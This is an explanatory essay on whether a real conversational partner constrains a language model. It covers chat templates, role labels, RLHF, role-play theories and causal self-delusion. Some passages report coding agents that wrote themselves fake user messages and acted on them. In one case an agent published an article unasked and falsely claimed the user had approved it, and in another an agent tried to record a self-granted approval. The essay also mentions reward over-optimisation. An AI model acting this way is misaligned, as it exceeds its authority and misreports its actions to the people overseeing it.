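# Does a real interlocutor constrain a language model, or does the model only continue text?

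## How another party's reply enters a language model

A large language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next after any stretch of text. Chatbots, customer-service assistants and coding agents all run on such programs. People who talk to one can object to what it says, turn down what it offers or leave. Between people, these actions limit what the other side can go on to say. Whether they limit a language model in the same way is disputed, because everything a person says reaches the model as text that the model could have produced itself. An interlocutor is the other party in a conversation, and it is live when it produces its replies in the moment, in response to what the model says. A constraint is a limit on what the model goes on to say or do.

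Suppose a customer service assistant that runs on a language model offers a customer a 40-dollar refund, and the next line is "No, I am closing my account". How that line can affect the model depends on how it entered the text.

### One text with labels in it

A model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text it has before it when it produces the next token is its context. For a context of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$ the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

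$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for who wrote the text. After the assistant makes an offer and the customer refuses it, the offer and the refusal both appear to the right of the bar, as part of the text that the next token depends on.

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base model Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009. A base model asked for the capital of France may respond by asking for the capital of Germany, because such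 questions sometimes appear on quiz sheets.

Engineers get a conversation out of a language model by writing it a script. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes an early version, in which the text sets up two characters, a user and an assistant. The software adds whatever the user types and the model writes the assistant's line, so the script grows by two turns each time. Present chat systems still work this way. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for open models, all such language models, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens".

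Role labels, which mark whether a passage in the context comes from the user, the model or a tool, have improved since 2023. Developers usually build them from special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that mark structure and have no linguistic content. A short piece of formatting code, the chat template, turns the list of messages into a single sequence. The markers vary between model families, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records them for each model because its experiment changes only the label around a passage and keeps the words identical. The format that OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and the model is meant to rank conflicting instructions in that order. The result of a weather lookup and a customer's refusal both reach the model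 as text, the first under the tool label and the second under the user label.

In the refund case, the context is a single sequence. It holds the company's instructions, the customer's complaint, the offer and the refusal, each under its label, and ends with an assistant label that has nothing after it. That last label prompts the model to answer. Without it, Hugging Face warns, a chat model may continue the user's message instead. Someone else can also write the first words of the model's turn, which is called a prefill, and the model continues from them. A label therefore marks whose turn a passage belongs to, but doesn't prove who wrote it.

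None of this alters the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its probabilities. The software sends the conversation to the model again at every turn, though under OpenAI's format developers should normally leave out the model's earlier private reasoning once it has given a final answer. Contexts also have a maximum length, and the software for the 2023 programming assistant dropped the earliest exchanges when the script exceeded that limit.

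### Why an assistant stops and waits

Nothing in particular makes a base model stop where one speaker's line ends, so it may go on to write the other speaker's reply, which is sometimes what researchers want. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives base models a transcript of a chat between a person and an assistant, without instructions, and ends the text with "User:" so that the most likely continuation is the person's next line.

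Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to work around the same tendency in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, where they ran base models as agents that call tools and wait for results. A base model has no special token for the end of its turn, so it would keep writing and eventually invent the tool's or user's reply. Their software therefore stopped the model as soon as it began a heading for another party's turn. Without this safeguard, a base model acting as a refund assistant could make its offer, write the customer's refusal, answer the refusal and continue both sides of the conversation until it reached the token limit.

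Post-training is the later training that makes a base model answer as an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations in which each assistant turn ends with an end-of-turn marker, and the model learns to give that marker a high probability where an answer is complete. In an exercise Lambert provides for readers, a small base model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives the same prompts short answers that end where they should. The marker cannot stop the model by itself, so OpenAI instructs anyone who builds the surrounding software to stop running the model when the marker appears. The pause in which a customer thinks over 40 dollars therefore depends on both the model producing the marker and the software responding to it.

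Post-training also treats the two speakers unequally. In pretraining every token counts as something to predict. In post-training, developers commonly mask the user's turns, which means that those turns stay in the context but drop out of the training loss. If $A$ is the set of positions that the assistant's tokens occupy, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t\in A}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The refusal affects the prediction of every assistant token after it, but the model gets no credit for predicting the refusal itself. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) think this asymmetry could lead a model to treat the assistant's part differently from all the others, and they report evidence that post-trained models respond differently to text they generated than to other text.

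Post-trained models can still write the user's side of a conversation. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) placed the user's label after an answer and let such models continue. After an answer with two cover letters, one concise and one long, GLM-4.7 wrote a terse complaint that the concise one was too long, as a person might. In another case, it filled the user's turn with the kind of planning notes an assistant writes before answering.

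Deployed systems sometimes write the other party's message themselves without being asked to. Young, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, occasionally wrote a message headed "Human:" while it was monitoring training runs unattended, and then did what the message asked. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking the agent for the five worst typos in a draft article. It listed five, wrote itself a message saying, in effect, that the typos were intentional and the article should be published, published the article, and later told Dwyer that he had sent the message.

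The cause is uncertain. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, suspected that the software around the model was labeling the model's internal reasoning as the user's. He then added that people had described similar problems with other interfaces and other companies' models, which is some evidence against a fault in one program. A commenter on Young's post guessed that the markers had broken and the model had continued as if it were in the user's turn. Such reports establish that an agent can act on an instruction nobody gave, but they cannot show which explanation is right, because users seldom see the token sequence.

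### Context, memory and training

A reply can change what a model does by three routes, and they differ mostly in how long the effect lasts.

A reply affects a language model most quickly through its present context. Once the other party's refusal is in the context, the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it, and an assistant that was about to confirm a refund may apologise, raise its offer or begin closing the account. The effect lasts until the conversation ends or the software removes the refusal from the context to make room.

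Some assistants also have stored memory. The software, or the model through a tool, writes a note such as "customer refused 40 dollars, wants to leave" and loads it into later conversations. The note is only text in the context and doesn't change the model's weights, but it can last for months, until somebody deletes it or the software stops loading it. Its accuracy depends on how well the software or model recorded the conversation. A commenter on Young's post described Claude Code writing itself a user's approval to edit CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that it loads in later sessions, so that a certain default would hold "going forward". The commenter interrupted it before it changed anything. If the edit had gone through, an approval that no user gave would have affected later sessions, where nobody could see its origin.

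A reply has the widest effect when developers use the conversation to adjust the model's weights, because it then influences every conversation the resulting model has, for as long as anyone runs that version or trains successors from it. But this route is slow and indirect. The weights do not change during an ordinary conversation, and most refusals probably never affect them. When a transcript does end up in pretraining data, the model learns to predict the refusal as it would any other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that a model's outputs do not affect its inputs during pretraining, because it predicts a fixed body of text.

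Reinforcement learning from human feedback does bring in people's reactions to a model's own answers, but at one remove. Raters compare two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. Developers then train a separate reward model $r$ to predict the raters' choices, usually on the assumption that

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

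A lead of one point in score corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers the answer, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent. In the next stage the assistant generates new answers, which no person needs to see. The reward model scores them, and the scores determine how the weights change. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy, and warns that a model can over-optimise against it, raising its score without pleasing people any better. Much of what people think of a model's answers therefore reaches the weights through a learned model of their ratings. Raters are also only judging an offer, so one who thinks 40 dollars is too little can mark it down but has no account to close. Where a program can check the answer, as in much mathematics and coding, developers can use the result of that check as the reward instead of human ratings.

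### Four refusals in the same words

"No, I am closing my account" can come to stand under the user's label, after the 40-dollar offer, in at least four ways.

| Who wrote the line | Does it depend on the offer? | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A live customer | Yes. She read the offer and answered it | She can close the account, complain, or stay for a better offer |
| A customer in an earlier conversation, whose recorded side the software replays | No. The same line would follow an offer of 400 dollars | The next recorded line follows, whatever the assistant says |
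| A second model that plays the customer | Yes. It had the offer in its context | It will answer another offer too, but it has no account |
| The assistant's own model, which ran on into the user's turn | Yes. It continued from its own offer | Nobody has refused, yet the assistant may act as if somebody had |

Researchers routinely use a second model as a user simulator. Asvin G. and Lindsey had a small Qwen model play the user in conversations with the models they were testing, starting from 30 open-ended topics. The self-written refusal is the case Young and Dwyer ran into, and it can do harm that the replay and the simulator ordinarily cannot. Acting on that refusal, an assistant with a tool for closing accounts could close the account of a customer who was still considering the 40 dollars.

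The words are the same in all four cases. If the labels and all the preceding text are also the same, the model computes the same next-token probabilities, and one side of the dispute bases its argument on this. The cases differ in where the line came from, whether a different offer would have received a different reply, and whether anyone is there to act on the refusal.

A live interlocutor can object, refuse and act on the refusal. Views differ on whether this limits a language model in a way that a simulated or recorded interlocutor does not. On one view it does not, because the reply is only more text to continue. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) describes the model as predicting both sides of the conversation and merely having permission to write one. Another view holds that the reply does constrain the model, because the model has to continue from words it did not write.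 A more demanding view holds that real resistance comes only from someone the speaker must answer to, who can ask the assistant for its reasons and hold it to a 40-dollar offer it made.

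## The view that a reply is only more text to continue

On this view, a customer's refusal reaches an assistant as a few more tokens, and the assistant's answer continues those tokens and everything before them. People who hold this view accept that the refusal changes what the assistant writes next, but they don't think it matters whether there was a real customer.

### One program for both parts

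Ben Schmidt thought it was a category error to look for somebody on the other side of the chat. He wrote *You've never talked to a language model* in February 2023, when people were arguing about the strange behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In his account, a language model processes a conversation, infers its current state and predicts what comes next, with no information about which participant it is. He compared it with a chess engine. If someone spun the board around mid-game, so that the players swapped pieces, two human players would probably play a bit worse while they remade their plans. Two engines would play as before, because an engine computes a move for whichever side is to move.

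For Schmidt, the chatbot is a character that the model writes, no more real than Hamlet. A user's refusal is then an event in a story, and its effect depends on the story. Schmidt argued that once the Bing chatbot had declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose, the character had to keep returning to the subject, because people in stories rarely confess a secret love and then happily let it go. By the same reasoning, "no" would usually lead to an apology or a better offer in a customer service transcript, but might lead to more pursuit in a romance.

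The chess comparison illustrates only that an engine's next move depends on the position, not on who produced it. An engine that can play either color is still limited by what the other side plays. If the opponent captures its queen, the engine has to go on without one, even though it could have found the capture itself. A model's ability to write both parts of a conversation is therefore no evidence that the other part leaves it unconstrained.

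Present assistants are also probably less indifferent than Schmidt's engines to which side they play. Asvin G. and Lindsey think a view like his is natural for a model that has only been through pretraining. But they think post-training breaks the symmetry between the assistant and every other character, because it usually counts only the assistant's tokens. Similarly, a chess engine trained mostly on White's moves would probably play worse as Black. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that post-trained models predicted the next word with markedly more certainty in the assistant's turns than in the user's.

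### Role play with nobody behind the role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed this view further in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The script at the start of a chatbot's context describes one of the speakers as a helpful assistant. The most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the model plays that part. As the conversation grows, it adds to the description and can overwrite it, so a user can coax the chatbot into a quite different part. They explain the lovesick Bing chatbot in the same way. Its training text is full of love triangles, and a suitable conversation leads the model to play the rejected lover.

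An actor usually settles on a character before the play starts, but "Role play with large language models" argues that a model keeps a whole distribution of characters that fit the text so far and narrows it as the text gets longer. The paper calls the model, together with the software that samples from it, the simulator, and it calls the characters simulacra. It says that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own and no true voice underneath the parts.

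They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start and keep to it. The chatbot instead generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had fixed on one at the start.

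Shanahan and colleagues note that the model could easily fix this by writing the object down in a monologue that the user can't see. But the note would disappear if the software drops the model's private reasoning between turns, as OpenAI's format normally requires. On this view, a commitment, such as an assistant's offer of 40 dollars to a customer, binds the assistant only to the extent that it is still in the context and makes some continuations more likely than others.

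The view also has a consequence for refusals that is easy to miss. If the model keeps a distribution over characters, then any line in the conversation can shift that distribution, including lines that belong to somebody else. Write $k$ for a character the assistant might turn out to be, $c$ for the context so far and $r$ for the customer's reply. An ideal predictor would update by Bayes' rule:

$$P(k\mid c,r)=\frac{P(k\mid c)\,P(r\mid k,c)}{\sum_j P(j\mid c)\,P(r\mid j,c)}$$

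Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far fits a patient clerk with a probability of 80 per cent and a pushy one with a probability of 20 per cent, and that customers in written dialogues walk out on patient clerks 30 per cent of the time and on pushy ones 60 per cent. After the customer writes "No, I am closing my account", the probability of the pushy clerk rises from 20 to 33 per cent. She meant to stop the assistant, but her refusal has made it a little more likely to push. Developers use post-training partly to hold the assistant's character steady, but a model that did behave this way would be treating the refusal as information about what kind of story it is in rather than as a limit.

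Shanahan and colleagues discuss only the base model. They also concede that once role play has real effects, through the user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look "a little moot". For example, an assistant playing a clerk can actually close an account if it has access to the accounts.

### Whether the model expects anything of the other party

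Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Like Schmidt, he thinks that a person's reply fails to confront a language model, but his premise is nearly the opposite. Schmidt's model predicts both sides of the conversation, whereas Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models have no prediction of what the person will say and "will not be surprised by what happens next".

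Patel objected that a model can predict what a user is likely to say when asked. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but he did not count the answer as a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model makes no adjustment when the person says something else. Patel then pointed to models that identify an error in their approach to a mathematics problem and start again, and he suggested that next-token prediction consists of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

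The view that a reply is only more text to continue is wrong as a description of the computation. While a model reads a customer's message, it computes probabilities for the next token after each token it reads, although the software ignores them because the customer has already supplied the words. Some of that calculation still affects the model's later predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models keep an internal measure of how improbable the latest input token was. They also found that this measure causally affects how certain the model is about what comes next, so in this limited sense a refusal can surprise a model.

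Sutton's point about learning is stronger. With the weights fixed, a customer who turns down a generous offer doesn't make the model any better at predicting the next customer. The phrase "what they should say" fairly describes post-training that trains the model only on the assistant's tokens, but it describes pretraining poorly, since there the model had to predict everyone's tokens. His underlying complaint is that the reply doesn't correct the model in any lasting way. That seems right for most deployed assistants, but it applies equally to a live customer and a recorded one, so it can't be what makes them equivalent, and the view needs a different argument for that claim.

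### The argument from identical transcripts

The four refund cases of the live customer, the recording, the second model and the assistant's own runaway text provide one. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. While the weights are fixed, the probabilities of the model's next token depend only on its context.
2. Any of the four sources can put the refusal into exactly the same context.
3. So the probabilities of the next token are the same in all four cases.
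4. A live customer constrains the model in a way that the other sources do not only if her being there changes those probabilities.
5. So a live customer does not constrain the model in any way that the other sources do not.

The first three steps don't make the conclusion obvious, because they are about computation and step 4 is a claim about what constraint is.

The computational part is very secure for the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, its internal state at that position, and it computes that state from the states at the same and earlier positions in the layer below:

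$$h_t^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position, $\ell$ is the layer, the weights determine the function $F_\ell$, and the bottom state $h_t^{(0)}$ depends only on the token and its position. The formula does not include how the token got there. A model processes one token at a time when it writes a sentence, storing intermediate results for reuse, but it can process all the tokens at once when it reads a sentence that somebody else typed. Both procedures evaluate the same functions on the same inputs, so they produce the same internal states. If the assistant's own model wrote the refusal, the only trace of the random draw that picked "No" over "Thanks" is the word "No".

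The states match except for tiny errors, which arise because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers depends on how much text they process at once. These errors can occasionally change the choice between two tokens that are almost tied. The contexts also have to match token for token, not just word for word. A model can produce "closing" as two tokens where the software would have turned a customer's typed "closing" into one, so the contexts differ although they look the same on a screen.

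Step 1 is also a claim about the model, not the whole product. The software around the model may check whether the customer has logged in, or pass the word "closing" to a human manager, and what it does can depend on who is really there. A developer could even write the result of the login check into the context, as a line stating that the next message comes from a verified customer. That would make the live case different from the others, but it would do so by adding more text, and whoever controls the software could add the same line to a recording.

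### A brain that receives the same signals

The argument is not specific to transformers. It also applies to a person, with the state of her brain in place of the weights and the signals arriving along her nerves in place of the context. If an apparatus could supply exactly the signals she would get from a friend telling her no, her brain would respond as if the friend were in the room, apart from any element of chance. By steps 4 and 5, her friend does not constrain her in any way that the apparatus does not, and the same holds for everyone she has ever dealt with.

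A few philosophers might accept this, but they would give up the contrast between people and language models that made the view interesting. To keep the contrast, defenders of the view need a further premise that is true of models and false of people.

One possible difference between models and people is how easily a live conversation can be replaced with a fake. Developers routinely give models recorded and invented conversations, but faking a whole conversation for a person, down to every nerve signal, is practically impossible and has never been done. This difference is real, and it gives a model much less reason to be confident that somebody is there, but it only concerns what the model can find out. A person who can't tell a live voice on the telephone from a good recording is still influenced by the caller when the voice is live.

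Another possible reason for this view is that a model gets only words, without a face or a tone of voice. But a human clerk who works through a chat window gets the same words. When "No, I am closing my account" appears on her screen, she can't tell from that line whether it came from a customer, a bot or a test script that her employer is running. Nobody would conclude from this that customers place no limits on her. Asked why, most people would probably mention things outside the window, such as the money the company loses or the manager who will ask what happened. A defender of the view can reply that the model has nothing comparable at stake. That may be true, but it is a claim about the model's position in the world, and the fact that the transcripts are identical doesn't support it.

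A defender of this view could also appeal to memory. A conversation changes a person, but a developer can run a model from the same context a thousand times, and each run starts with no trace of the others. This is the same as Sutton's point about learning. The lack of memory limits how long any constraint lasts, but it does not show that there is none during the conversation.

### One transcript and the conversations it might have been

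The argument compares the four cases after the assistant has offered 40 dollars and been refused, so the offer and the reply are the same in each. But when people say that somebody constrained them, much of what they mean is that the other person would have responded differently to a different action. A live customer might have accepted 400 dollars, which the recorded one would also have refused.

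Write $S$ for the source of the reply, $C$ for the context and $Y$ for what the assistant does next. Steps 1 to 3 establish that, once the context is given, the source makes no further difference:

$$P(Y\mid C=c,\,S=s)=P(Y\mid C=c)$$

How the assistant behaves over many conversations is a different quantity, because the source affects which contexts come about in the first place:

$$P(Y\mid S=s)=\sum_c P(Y\mid C=c)\,P(C=c\mid S=s)$$

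Suppose the assistant offers 40 dollars in half of its conversations and 80 dollars in the other half. Live customers refuse the lower offer 90 per cent of the time and the higher one 20 per cent of the time, so they refuse in 55 per cent of conversations. The recording always refuses. Suppose also that the assistant starts to close the account after 80 per cent of refusals and never after an acceptance. It then starts to close the account in 80 per cent of conversations with the recording and 44 per cent of conversations with live customers. The model's probabilities given each context are the same in both cases, as step 3 requires, but its overall behaviour differs.

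So step 4 is false if "changes those probabilities" means changing them for a given context. A live party can limit what a model does by making some contexts likely and others rare. Sutton told Patel that a system that predicts tokens doesn't influence them. That is true of pretraining, where the text is already written. But when a live customer is reading, the size of the offer affects what comes next in the context.

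Over several turns, a recording also tends to become distinguishable from a live customer. If the assistant asks which of two accounts the customer wants to close, a live customer can name one, while the recording continues to its next line. From then on the contexts differ, and the argument no longer applies to them. Experiments that compare live conversations with replays can therefore find differences that comparing a single next token would not reveal.

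However, the objection separates the live customer only from the recording, not from the second model. A user simulator that refused the low offer nine times in ten and the high one two times in ten would produce the same 44 per cent. Even if the assistant's own model went on to write the customer's turn, that turn would depend on the offer the model had just made. How closely simulators match real people has to be measured. If one matched them perfectly, the ability to answer differently would no longer distinguish the live customer, and any remaining difference would have to lie outside the text.

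### What the words are about

Many philosophers hold that what a person's words and thoughts mean depends partly on things outside that person's head, a position called externalism about content. Hilary Putnam imagined two people who are alike in every internal respect but live on different planets. The lakes on one planet contain water, while those on the other contain a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. When the two people say "water", they are talking about different liquids.

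An externalist can grant that the tokens are the same in all four refund cases and still deny that the assistant says or does the same thing. When a live customer reads "I have closed your account", the sentence is about a particular account and is true or false of it. In a replay, it may be about an account closed months ago. When a second model plays the customer, there is no account unless the testers have set one up.

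This reply assumes that a language model's words can be about things outside it, which the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi denies. *The Computational Search for Unity* (Fazi, 2024) borrows the idea of synthesis from Immanuel Kant, for whom a mind unifies many separate representations into one whole. Fazi argues that a language model does something structurally similar when it relates words to one another, so its output is real language and not an imitation. But she also holds that the model has no senses and its words have no referents, so it puts together "not the world as such but a world". It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it won't connect either word with childhood summers on the Mediterranean. Fazi is writing about representation rather than customers and refunds, but if she is right, a refusal is one more element for the model to fit into a world of its own,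 and it is hard to see how the state of a customer's account could affect what the model means.

Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), agrees that models produce genuine language but denies that they have a separate world. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can't make sense of a speaker whose whole way of conceiving things is closed to us. To recognize a speaker's noises as language, we have to translate many of them, and to do that we have to assume that the speaker is mostly talking about the same things as we are. Denson argues that a reader can likewise call a model's statement false only by taking it to be about something in the shared world and then checking. He thinks the model's words are connected to things through the people who wrote the training text, who serve, in effect, as its external senses. Those people had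 beliefs about the world, and although training breaks the link between any one belief and any one sentence, their beliefs still shape the output as a whole. Fazi replies to Denson in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* and maintains that models construct a representational world within themselves.

Denson's argument seems stronger, at least for an assistant whose statements people check against a ledger. But the connection he describes doesn't help the externalist set the live case apart. It runs through the people who wrote the training text, who finished writing before any of the four refusals arrived, so "account" has the same general meaning in every case. The externalist needs a connection through the present customer, for example that "your account" refers to hers because she is the one who wrote in. This is plausible, and the phrase works that way when a human clerk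 uses it.

If the externalist is right about that as well, the same tokens amount to different acts in the four cases, such as informing a customer or informing nobody. This undermines the conclusion in step 5 if constraint covers what the model does in the world as well as which tokens it produces. But it does not show that a live customer makes the assistant more careful, more honest or more likely to give way. An assistant that would lie to a simulated customer would tell a live one the same lie in the same context. The only difference is that the live customer could be deceived.

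None of these objections refutes step 3, so a live customer can affect the model's next word only through what enters the context. If a model can tell a real person from a simulated one, it must do so from the text, perhaps because real people write differently or answer awkward questions in ways a simulator does not. Anyone who thinks live parties constrain models must therefore find the difference either in the words those parties produce over a whole conversation or in what happens to people and accounts afterwards.

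## The view that a reply constrains because the model did not write it

On this view, a limit is external when it comes from something other than the model's own output. Someone who holds this view can accept that an assistant computes the same next-token probabilities whether the customer or the assistant's own model wrote a refusal, but would add that the probabilities are mistaken if the model wrote it. Suppose a customer turns down 40 dollars. Her "no" is evidence about reasons the assistant can't see, such as how much money she lost or what a rival company has promised her. If the model continues past its own turn and writes the same "no" for her, that text is not evidence about her.

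### Seeing and doing

The argument depends on a distinction between observing that something has happened and making it happen. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. A farmer who finds that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes can infer something about the season, and therefore about how much rain to expect. If she turns it on for ten minutes herself, she can't infer anything about the season from that, although the pavement gets just as slippery.

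Write $t$ for the season, $r$ for rain, $s$ for slipperiness and $d$ for the time the sprinkler runs. When the farmer only observes $d$, the probabilities of everything else are

$$p(t,r,s\mid d)=p(t\mid d)\,p(r\mid t)\,p(s\mid d,r)$$

When she sets it, which the notation marks as $do(d)$, they are

$$p(t,r,s\mid do(d))=p(t)\,p(r\mid t)\,p(s\mid d,r)$$

The only change is that $p(t\mid d)$ becomes $p(t)$. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value is no longer evidence about its usual causes, but it still has its usual effects.

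### A prize in one box and a frog in the other

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, applies this distinction to models that both predict and produce sequences. Its smallest example is a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert's games that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

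Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the player opens and $o$ what the player finds. As a predictor of the expert, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has chosen box 1, the prize must be there, because this expert never chooses wrongly. The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right:

$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1$$

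Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random according to its own probabilities. If it picks box 1, that choice goes into the history, and the same formula again gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in the chosen box. The result would be the same for box 2. The correct probability is 1/2, since a random choice between two boxes finds the prize half the time.

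Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize only because the location of the prize had caused it. Nothing of that kind caused the model's choice, so the model should treat its choice as an intervention. Its probabilities for the location then stay where they were, $P(\theta\mid do(a))=P(\theta)=1/2$, and the prediction comes out correctly:

$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

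The model does learn where the prize is when it looks inside the box. There are two ways of updating after that. The sign $\propto$ means that the results are scaled so that the probabilities of the two boxes add up to 1:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)$$

The formula with $do(a)$ leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$, but keeps $P(o\mid\theta,a)$, the probability of the response $o$ given $\theta$ and $a$. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

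The right formula depends on what causes what. If somebody placed the prize only after seeing which box the player chose, the choice would be good evidence about where the prize ended up. Likewise, an assistant's offer of 40 dollars may annoy a customer, so the assistant can reasonably use the offer to predict her mood afterwards. But making the offer gives the assistant no evidence about how annoyed she was when she wrote in.

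### When a model outvotes the reply

With two boxes, looking inside corrects the delusion. In a longer game the delusion can persist even after the model sees results, as Ortega and colleagues showed in a small simulation with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model had a description of an imperfect expert, who played the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. It imitated this expert for 20 rounds without being told which machine was best.

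In three runs, the model treated its own choices as evidence. In one of these it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five rounds paid out. In another it settled mainly on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. In three other runs, the model treated its choices as interventions. It tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the theory, but the arithmetic behind them is easy to check. Each time the model plays a machine and treats this as the expert's choice, the odds that this machine is the best, rather than any particular other one, go up sixfold (0.6 against 0.1). A round without a payout divides those odds by three (0.25 against 0.75). A losing round therefore doubles the odds in favor of the machine that just lost.

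A refusal may fail to constrain a model even though the model did not write it. An assistant that keeps making the same offer, and treats its own persistence as evidence that someone well informed is making it, could become more likely to repeat the offer with each customer who refuses. The model would take each refusal into account but give more weight to its own words.

In language models, the hidden variable is whatever the writers of the training text knew or intended but did not write down. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually looked it up, so once the name is in the context, the model may treat it as something such a person wrote and go on to defend it. Ortega and colleagues describe a case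 where a user supplies the first and third words of a sentence and the model supplies the second. The model should use its own word to understand the sentence, but shouldn't count it as evidence about what the user has in mind.

Ortega and colleagues proved their result for idealised predictors, so it does not settle how much of this happens in practice. They expect the error to be small when the other party's words make the hidden facts clear. It is likely to be large when those words are ambiguous and the model cannot ask for more. For example, an assistant is more prone to delusion about why a customer is leaving if she has written only "refund please" than if she has explained her reasons in three paragraphs.

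### Teaching a model which words are its own

Training can teach the difference, at least in theory. In the method that Ortega and colleagues describe, an expert who knows the hidden facts stays on hand while the model practises. For the refund assistant, this could be an experienced clerk with the customer's file open. At each of its turns, the assistant gives probabilities for what the clerk would offer, then draws an offer of its own from those probabilities. The clerk reveals what she would have offered, and the training penalises the assistant by

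$$-\log P(\text{the clerk's offer}\mid\text{the conversation so far})$$

The customer then receives the assistant's offer instead of the clerk's, and the conversation continues from there. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the model learns from an action that nobody took. When the customer replies, the ordinary penalty applies to the words she actually wrote, and they call this factual teaching.

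The method works because the assistant chose its offers without seeing the file. In the practice conversations, a low offer from the assistant is no more common with customers who would accept it than with customers who wouldn't, once the earlier conversation is the same. The assistant therefore gains nothing by reading its own past offers as clues. Provided the model is flexible enough, training brings it to

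$$P(\text{clerk's offer}\mid\text{past offers},\text{replies})=Q(\text{clerk's offer}\mid do(\text{past offers}),\text{replies})$$

Here the past offers are the assistant's own, $P$ is the model's probability, and $Q$ is the true probability of what the clerk would offer. The model on the left has no symbol for an intervention, but it ends up with the probabilities you get by treating its past actions as interventions.

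Recordings of good clerks can't replace the clerk. If the assistant offers 60 dollars where the recorded clerk offered 40, the recording doesn't contain the customer's answer to 60. The trainers could continue from another recording in which a clerk did offer 60, but that clerk may have offered it because of something in that customer's file. More recordings don't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem. They also noted a difficulty peculiar to conversation. Either party might write any given word, so a model would have to learn to handle every token both as its own and as somebody else's.

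Role labels could help with this by marking which tokens the model should treat as evidence. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the brain, where the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command so that they don't mistake a person's own movement for something in the surroundings. Researchers suspect that this is why people can't tickle themselves. But a label helps only when it is right. In the cases Young and Dwyer reported, the model's own words appeared under the user's label, which should make a model treat them as evidence. Labels may not be the only clue, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found signs that post-trained models respond differently to text they generated themselves.

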